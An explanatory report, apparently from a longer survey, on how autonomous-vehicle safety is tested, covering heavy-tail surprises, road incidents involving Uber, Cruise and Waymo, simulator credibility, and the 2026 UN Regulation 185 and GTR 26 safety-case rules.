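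When a test route is harsher than ordinary driving, each failure on it should count for less. If heavy rain makes up 1% of ordinary driving and 20% of the test, a failure in the rain counts as one-twentieth of a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies this idea in a simulator, where dangerous traffic is easy to produce. The method starts from a given probability distribution of traffic conditions, so it will never test a condition missing from that distribution, however many simulations it runs.

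Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, conclude that no method they reviewed can fully replace road driving. They acknowledge that their ratings of the methods are subjective, but the main pattern is clear enough from the arithmetic. The methods that save the most road driving do it by relying on a list of behaviours or triggers, and the driving they replace was the part of the test that could find something missing from the list.

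### When every surprise is different

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that nobody can anticipate every rare case a car's neural networks will meet, yet ISO 21448 requires the developer to determine how much those cases add to the remaining risk. If a search for unknown scenarios finds none, there might be few left, or the search might have been poor.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, adds that finding and fixing surprises may achieve very little. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and are each tested for a billion miles.

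| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Seen during the test | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Far more than before | 1.01 million |

The two cars start with the same failure rate and their developers make the same effort, but the second car improves by 1%. It faces what Koopman calls a heavy tail, a great many events that are each too rare to matter alone but together make up most of the risk. The coupon-collector method described earlier does not detect a heavy tail. A team can be confident that it has seen every category more common than one in 10,000, while thousands of rarer ones add up to a large share of traffic.

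Koopman later points out, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that a surprise can be a new combination of ordinary things. He compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should drive on after the pedestrian has crossed, but has to wait for the worker to turn the sign round. A training set might well include people, poles and stop signs but neither scene. Koopman also argues that retraining on a known problem doesn't always fix it, so even the 1% may be optimistic.

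*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives a reason to expect the real world to look something like the second column, since dangerous events are rare and driving scenes can vary in very many ways. But Koopman's figures are invented for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

A developer could find out by driving the billion miles. Both of Koopman's cars would meet about 1,000 surprises over that distance. Nearly all of them would be repeats for the car with 100 kinds of surprise, but only about five would be for the car with 100,000 kinds. The share of surprises that are new therefore shows roughly how much danger is still unlisted. This means driving can measure the total risk of the unknown unsafe area without a list of what is in it, so it is too strong to say that no procedure can. But at the pace of the test fleet in RAND's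 example, a billion miles would take about 46 years, and the software and the traffic would have to stay the same throughout. The developer would also have to notice every surprise, including those that ended well. No developer can do this before launch, so in practice the objection stands.

### Limiting the harm from what remains

Developers can still reduce the risk from surprises they have not found, for example by restricting the operational design domain (ODD). If nine-tenths of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise occur only at night or in rain, a car that drives only on dry days will encounter a tenth as many, even though nobody has identified any of them. Fixing surprises in the billion-mile test never achieved a reduction close to that. But the remaining surprises are as varied as before, and the benefit is lost if the car fails to detect that it has started to rain. If the developer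 later extends the ODD to wet nights, the car will also face the surprises that occur then.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a car itself needs some way to detect unfamiliar situations, so that it can stay safe without understanding what it sees. It might slow down, stop, or ask a remote assistant for help. If the car detected nine in ten of these situations and responded safely each time, the risk from them would fall tenfold, even if no two were alike.

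Such a monitor is hard to build and harder to test. Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases it was not trained for, so a car may never request help. If it does, the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot correct. A power cut could make many cars request help at once. To measure the monitor's success rate, the developer needs surprises that were not used to design it, and any collection of them is likely to miss the rare ones that matter.

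Monitoring can also work across a fleet. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an argument in which the company reports unusual situations and near misses, and responds before something similar causes a loss. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this kind of feedback process, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The argument depends on near misses happening before crashes, and Koopman and colleagues warn that surprises may be correlated. For example, a hurricane could produce dozens of new situations in one afternoon.

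The third option is to release the cars gradually. A small fleet meets few surprises, and the company can respond to each one with a fix or a tighter ODD before adding more cars. Commercial service also produces the hours that no test fleet could. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would reach 30 million hours in a little over eight years. Until then, passengers and other road users bear a risk that the developer has not measured.

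Larger fleets meet more surprises, since more cars are driving in more cities. Koopman thinks that collecting data and fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough for the first small fleets, but not for large ones. He also points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each software update may invalidate earlier experience. If the software changes every week, the thousand cars collect only 70,000 hours on each version. After a week without an event, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one event in about 23,000 hours, a bound more than 400 times weaker than the target. To claim more, the developer has to show that the update left the car's behaviour unchanged in the situations the earlier hours covered, including those that nobody has listed.

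## What road incidents showed about the tests

Driverless cars have now driven enough on public roads to run into some unexpected problems, and the best accounts of these come through two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives a filing whenever a company recalls vehicles or software.

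A test programme can miss a dangerous situation because the scenario catalogue has no category for it, or because testers never ran that category under the conditions that made it dangerous. Testers can also run the right scenario and pass behaviour they should have failed. Companies rarely publish enough to show which of these happened. Neither Cruise's 2023 recall filing nor Waymo's 2025 filing on school buses describes the tests run before release, so outsiders have to infer what went wrong in testing from how the car failed.

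### Situations missing from the list

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists the limits Uber had set for testing, and the conditions were within them. The car was on a mapped route at no more than 45 mph, the road was dry, and Uber allowed testing at night, when the crash happened.

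The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Even under Uber's limits on automatic braking, the car could have stopped about 42 metres after it began to brake. But the software kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk.

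The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision.

Uber knew that people crossed the road like this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummy pedestrians but did not prepare its software for jaywalkers. The NTSB named the operator's inattention while looking at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment among the contributing factors.

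Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to treat jaywalking as a possible goal, and to brake hard even if this only softens the impact. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only the crash that had prompted the changes, but the result suggests that a simulator could have exposed the problem if someone had written the scenario.

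A coverage score based on road type, speed, weather and light would have been high after 50,000 trips, even though the list of scenarios had no category for a person walking across the lanes. Checking the list against recorded traffic, as de Gelder and colleagues do, could have revealed the gap. The labels for that traffic would have had to come from somewhere other than the car's own software, which never recognised the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian.

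A different kind of omission appeared in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* A scenario usually has one ego vehicle, so a catalogue can include the obvious category of a junction with dead traffic lights and still have none for a whole fleet stopping across a city. Each car might pass its own test by stopping safely, even if the fleet as a whole blocks traffic.

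### Ordinary conditions in an untested combination

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the software had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car correctly before the crash.

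Nothing in Cruise's account suggests that the car had left its operational design domain (ODD). The fault could occur when the car hit a person who was low on the ground in front of it. Scenario catalogues ordinarily include pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, but Cruise's earlier tests seem not to have combined them, because it took the company about three weeks of searching driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. Cruise then updated the software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

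Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA (2025). At that rate, a fleet with the same fault could have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks on average.

A coverage table that paired the pedestrian's posture with the point of impact would have had an empty cell for this combination. But testing it would also have meant keeping the simulation running after the first contact. Under the pass mark used earlier for the cut-in, any collision is a failure, so the tester has no reason to continue the run, and the car's behaviour after a crash goes untested.

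Flooding exposed a simpler combination of conditions, deep water on a fast road. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews had already pulled another Waymo car out of high water in the city on 4 April. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the cars might slow for standing water without stopping. Testing every pair of conditions would have covered this case if the list of conditions included water too deep to cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather limits, which had allowed the cars onto those roads.

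Smaller recalls follow a similar pattern. In 2023, Cruise corrected software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, 2023). Waymo's software made the same kind of error with a vehicle under tow (NHTSA, 2024). In both cases, the car had to predict the path of something that does not move like a single ordinary vehicle.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) records that a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. The Robot Report gives two causes: the software assigned the pole a "low damage score", and the map left out the hard edge of the alley. Waymo corrected both. On most streets, a mapped kerb would probably have kept the car away from the pole, so tests there might never have exposed the scoring error.

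### Dangerous behaviour that a test could pass

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its warning signals on. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. Together, these could cause a car waiting for a bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. An update reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Tests of earlier releases could not have caught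 the fault because it appeared only with the August release.

Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions from this fault. A test that failed the car only for collisions would have passed every one of these encounters, and covering more kinds of school-bus encounter would only have added passes. To catch the fault, testers would have had to include the traffic rule and fail the car if it moved before the bus turned off its signals.

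The violations continued after the update. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in one case, on 12 January 2026, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A simulation in which the remote assistant is always right could not reproduce this failure.

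On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive at speed into closed lanes in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem.

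*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars were back by October and had 11 more closed-lane incidents by 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued another recall. Waymo certainly knew about this category of incident by then, so its tests probably covered too few kinds of closures or passed behavior they should have failed. On the day of that recall, Waymo also recalled its software because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

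The result of a test can also depend on when it starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

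That comparison begins when the child appears, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. A human driver who had slowed down earlier, on seeing double-parked cars and other children, might not have hit her. If a test starts when the child steps out, the car can score well even if it was going too fast. NHTSA is also asking how the car should behave around schools at drop-off time.

### What fleet safety figures add

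Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Neither figure is very informative unless we know how Waymo calculated it. The comparison would have to cover similar roads and allow for the many minor human crashes that nobody reports.

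Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, not far short of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to measure an injury rate to within 20%. That distance is much less useful for measuring the death rate, because a fleet as deadly as the average driver would have about a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths over it.

A driverless car can also have a good crash record and still have a serious fault. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it would not change a crash rate. Waymo also compares its record around buses with that of human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer points to more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin, where Waymo had about two dozen at the time. But the larger number comes from a whole city's traffic, and a fair comparison would divide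 each number by how many times those drivers met a stopped bus.

Fleet figures and incident reports both leave open how good the tests were. The measure would be

share caught = dangerous situations found in testing ÷ (those found in testing + those missed)

Road incidents reveal only some of the situations that testing missed, and how many they reveal depends on how closely the vehicles are monitored. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would have had far fewer violations to report. Faults found in testing stay in company records, so Waymo's 12 citations don't show how many other faults its tests caught that year.

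## How regulators judge the simulator and the safety argument

In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a manufacturer needs type approval for each kind of vehicle it sells. Unlike the public, the approval authority can ask for the company's test records before a car goes on sale. Much of this evidence comes from simulation, so the authority has to decide whether to trust the simulator before it can judge what the results show about the car.

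### Whether to believe the simulator

Simulation credibility is justified confidence that a simulator's results are good enough for a stated use. A simulator that models dry tyres well may be reliable for the motorway cut-in but not for the same cut-in in the rain. The assessment therefore starts with scope, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and manoeuvres for which the manufacturer wants to rely on the results. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by the simulator company rFpro, reports that the UN's draft rules ask manufacturers to describe their toolchains (the linked programs that simulate the traffic, the sensors and the car) and state their scope, limitations and assumptions.

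Testers then compare simulated runs with real ones. Suppose a tester drives several cut-ins on a proving ground against a soft target, simulates the same runs, and records the smallest gap between the vehicles each time. The simulated gap is never more than 1.5 metres larger than the real one. If the car has to stay at least 2 metres from the van, the tester should accept a simulated run only when the gap stays above 3.5 metres:

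gap needed in simulation = gap needed on the road + largest error found

A simulated gap of 3 metres settles nothing, so the tester has to drive that run on the track or improve the simulator.

This error limit holds only for conditions like those in the comparisons. Suppose the error arises because the simulated radar reports the van 0.18 seconds too early. In that time, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by 1.5 metres at a closing speed of 30 km/h and by 3 metres at 60 km/h. A tester who applied the limit from slower cut-ins to faster ones would pass some that are dangerous on a real road.

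The number of comparisons matters too. By the zero-event formula, about 60 comparisons without an error above 1.5 metres would show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur in no more than 5% of runs. But a developer may want to show that no more than one cut-in in a thousand ends in a death. A simulator that could exceed its error limit in one run out of twenty can't establish that, however many runs it completes. Showing by comparison alone that such errors occur in no more than one run in a thousand would take about 3,000 track runs, and simulation is meant to replace that driving. The developer therefore needs other reasons to expect small errors, such as well-tested physics and good records of how engineers built and checked the models.

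Testers can also check the parts of a toolchain separately. 51WORLD's *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系* (2026), an announcement from a Chinese simulation company, describes two such checks. In one, engineers compare real and simulated camera images of a chessboard pattern and measure the distance between matching corners of the squares. In the other, they compare how the real and simulated cars accelerate, brake and steer, using measures such as speed, sideways acceleration and rate of turn. The chessboard check can show that the simulated camera puts objects in the right place, but testers need a separate test to find out whether the car's neural network recognises a simulated pedestrian as readily as a real one.

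Each comparison applies to one version of the simulator. The same 51WORLD release reworked the engine that draws the camera images, raising the rate for a 4K camera from 2.7 to 60 frames per second. The new images may be as accurate as the old ones, but engineers would have to repeat at least some comparisons to find out. A manufacturer therefore needs to record which versions of the simulator, the scenario files and the driving software produced each result.

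### A standard for qualifying simulators

Highways News reported on 5 November 2026 that ISO had issued ISO/PAS 34506:2026 (*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG at the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, and Transport Canada funded the research behind it.

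The document provides for qualifying a simulator at three levels: its performance, the process of developing it, and the way testers use it. A simulator can be sound at one level and weak at another. It might match every track run, but its developers might change it every week without retesting. Or a careful team might build a simulator that is accurate for dry roads, and a tester in another department might use it for wet ones. Comparing simulated gaps with real ones would not reveal either problem.

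UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, already included principles for assessing a virtual toolchain. Highways News therefore overstates slightly when it says there was previously no internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulation is trustworthy. The new document adds a qualification scheme that manufacturers, test organisations and authorities can share. A manufacturer can use it to support an application for approval, but still has to meet the regulation's requirements.

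Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driverless-car developer that contributed to the document, hopes it will "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". This suggests that the document may not yet fully cover simulators that generate scenes using learned models. Its principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft as well as cars.

### From fixed tests to scenario lists

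UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers a single function, automated lane keeping on motorways, and at first allowed it only up to 60 km/h. For a cut-in, the original text gives a formula. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever, with the other vehicle's front wheel 0.3 metres inside the lane,

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

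A car closing at speed v and braking at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose that speed. Dividing by v gives the time to collision, and adding 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds. An authority can test this on a track and get a clear result.

A few formulas can cover much of lane keeping because it involves few manoeuvres, but a robotaxi in a city meets far more situations than anyone could write formulas for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles and lists a wider set of scenarios, including cut-ins, parking, and a stationary obstacle revealed when the vehicle ahead changes lane. It also has one part on the credibility of virtual toolchains and another on reporting after release. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, wrote technical guidance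 on assessing the toolchains.

*Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French government document, finds the EU scenario lists still insufficient in places and proposes to extend them by combining their elements. DGITM (2025), the transport directorate of the French ministry, recommends about ten essential scenarios, mostly with fixed values, that all manufacturers would have to test. A short compulsory list would let an authority compare cars on the same runs. But a developer who knows the ten scenarios in advance can tune a car to pass them, so passing them can only be a minimum requirement.

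### The safety case in the 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems that share a technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, including the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to put into its own law.

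UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notice on Regulation 185, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of them do. It therefore cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

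Under both texts, test results count towards approval through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Smaller claims support it, and each of these needs evidence. For the cut-in, a small part of a safety case might run as follows:

- Claim: the car avoids collisions with vehicles that cut in on dry motorways by day.
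- Argument: the ranges in the logical scenario match real traffic, the simulator is credible within those ranges, and the car passed.
- Evidence: recorded cut-ins, track comparisons, and the results of the simulated runs.

An assessor can challenge any step of the safety argument. If the recordings come from six stretches of German motorway, the first step fails for a car sold in Japan, even if the car passed every run.

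The manufacturer must also operate a safety management system to find, assess and reduce hazards from development until the cars leave service. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, the system needs periodic audits by independent people inside and outside the company. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) add in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the obligations also apply to suppliers and software developers. An assessor could never check every simulation run, so the audits give some assurance about the runs that nobody outside the company examines.

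The texts require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no numerical threshold. Sidley quotes general requirements from the draft, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and finds no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. PEGASUS had found no single safety figure either, so the regulators had little precedent to draw on. Each authority must therefore decide what a careful driver would have done.

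### What the rules demand of scenarios

The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits, road types, weather, light and traffic. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the clauses that connect this domain to the tests. The table pairs those clauses with points an assessor could raise about the cut-in.

| What the manufacturer has to provide | Points to check in the cut-in |
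|---|---|
| A method for finding and generating normal, critical and failure situations, using data, expert knowledge and random methods | The source of the range of gaps, and a radar failure as the van moves over |
| A method for selecting scenarios, including some in which the car has to fall back to a safer state | Runs in which rain starts and the car leaves its ODD |
| Metrics and targets for "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" | Pairs or triples of values, and runs close to the rain limit |
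| Enough combined coverage from simulation, track and road | Gaps that only the simulator has tested |
| Tests suitable in "coverage, consistency, and relevance" | Track runs at the same speeds as the simulated ones |

An annex also allows testers to measure coverage by how the car behaved as well as by the scenarios it was given. Testers could then find, for example, that the car never had to brake hard in a set of cut-ins, even though the inputs filled every bin.

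Under these clauses, a manufacturer can no longer just report a large number of simulations without explaining how it chose them. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, is right about this, but it overstates the change when it reads the clauses as meaning that miles driven are not evidence. Real-world testing remains one of the three required kinds of test, and it is the most likely of them to reveal a situation missing from the list, which is the main worry in safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

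The word "reasonable" leaves the choice of metric and target to the manufacturer. With coarse enough bins, five runs can give 100% pair coverage of the cut-in. An authority that checks only the percentage would approve this. One that examines the bins could refuse, but it would then have to justify how fine they should be.

The draft guidance does little to settle how many tests a manufacturer should run. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but deletes references to statistical methods for sample size. Without such methods, two manufacturers could both say they had justified their choice, even if one had run a dangerous situation 300 times without a failure and the other 3,000 times, which supports a claim ten times stronger.

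SAE proposed a stronger check in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the amendment would let an assessor request tests of scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, or test the car at the edge of its ODD and outside it. This would help catch omissions like Uber's missing jaywalkers, if the assessor thought of them. Assessors have experience with other manufacturers' cars, which can reveal gaps that a single company would not notice.

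Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Commission proposal would allow these tests to be virtual if they fall within the scope of the toolchain. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, a radar signal that arrives too early will make the car look better than it is in both the manufacturer's and the assessor's results, so some of the confirmation has to take place on a track.

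### Unfinished parts of the text

On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, delegates received a proposal to add a paragraph to the GTR requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under informal review and records no vote on it. The working party on automated vehicles had already approved amendments to both texts in May and sent them forward, so the paragraph may have passed with that package. The adopted text of Regulation 185 consists of two documents (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the summary of the later one, GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), does not mention toolchains.

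The paragraph's adoption is therefore unconfirmed. The practical effect is probably small, since the draft GTR already included a duty to state scope and limitations, according to rFpro, and UN News reports that the adopted rules set strict credibility criteria for virtual tools. But a separate statement for each toolchain would help an assessor, because a manufacturer may use one simulator for planning software and another for cameras, with different limits.

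A Guidance and Interpretation Document is meant to explain how to meet the requirements, and it creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, including a framework for simulation credibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, so Regulation 185 could take effect about two months before there is an agreed explanation of it.

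Delegates have also found problems in the adopted text. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer might neglect a requirement that no assessor has instructions to check. Delegates at the meeting also discussed further work on credibility and testing for a second phase of rule-making, whose first session was due in The Hague in December.

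### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China is writing a national regulation that, its representative told the UN working party, builds on the draft GTR and adds further provisions. According to 51WORLD, the industry ministry published a mandatory standard for driver assistance on 27 June 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027. The ministry also posted the final draft of a mandatory standard for automated driving, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. 51WORLD has built 890 simulated scenarios for the automated driving standard, compared with 136 for the driver assistance standard, which suggests that Chinese approval will depend more on prescribed tests than UN approval does.

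In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority judges a simulator or a safety case before launch. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft GTR and explained that each party to the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting it or say in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

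The United Kingdom recognises type approvals under the UN agreement and has its own Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which uses a similar benchmark of careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) studied how to approve low-speed automated vehicles. It recommended a safety case report to the regulator instead of prescribed tests, because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method for assuring its safety. The UN texts later took the same approach for cars at any speed.

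### Approval that continues on the road

Permission under the 2026 rules depends on what happens after release. Vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-related data. Sandhu and colleagues list events the manufacturer must report, including collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Each car must allow a remote shutdown and then stay inactive until someone restores its authorisation. The framework also assumes that cars do not learn while in service, so until the next update they should run the software the authority assessed.

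These reports might not reveal every kind of dangerous behaviour. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, and illegal passing is not among the events that Sandhu and colleagues name. The European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators that would record near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US study of human driving. In separating crashes from normal driving, following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is promising for spotting dangerous moments, although neither measure would detect a car driving slowly past a stopped school bus. It also does not show how many crashes a fleet with a given number of near misses will have.

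Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to this whole approach to regulation. He studies the EU regulation of 2022 and identifies three changes in how regulators work. They use the ODD to limit where a car may drive, they test the behaviour of the whole system instead of how its components work, and they rely on road tests and surveillance after sale, which removes the boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about how the car will behave. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, and the public become subjects in an experiment. Regulation 185 takes the same three steps, so his criticism applies to it too.

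Regulators argue for monitored release because testing before sale cannot provide certainty, and an authority that insisted on it would never approve a car. They do not claim that approval removes all risk. An authority can ask for strong evidence before approval, restrict the ODD, and withdraw permission if the car's record on the road is bad. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) presents in-service reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

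Whether that loop protects people depends on its speed, which varies with the kind of harm. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would need about 14 months to measure its injury rate to within 20%. Showing that its death rate was no worse than human drivers' would take more than two and a half years, even if nobody died. A large software update could make part of that record obsolete. The loop can be much faster for faults that show up as frequent, visible errors. Waymo updated all its cars about eight weeks after the first known school-bus violation, but the violations continued.

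Eriksson is right that this is an experiment on public roads. Regulators argue that no better test exists, but this does not address his point about the people involved, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take part. Authorities could reduce the risk to pedestrians by tying fleet size to the evidence collected so far, so that a car with an unmeasured death rate does not appear in fifty cities at once. They could also publish the reports so that people outside the company and the authority can check whether the record supports further expansion.

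The feedback loop also requires the manufacturer to find the cause of a failure. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to two parts of its software, but some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan told the Sydney meeting that such end-to-end systems make it hard to see why a car acted as it did or to reproduce its behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in a later update, governments and industry broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to these systems without treating them as a special case. Japan proposes further work on explainability as the basis for finding causes and correcting faults, followed by possible changes to the regulation or its guidance.

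## Testing driving systems in generated worlds

Engineers build most of a conventional simulator by hand, so an authority can ask what each part does and compare it with track tests. Several developers now also test driving software in worlds that a learned model generates as the car moves through them. These worlds can contain things that no engineer has modelled and no fleet has recorded, but testers find out only afterwards what the car encountered and whether it was realistic enough for the test to count.

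### The Waymo World Model

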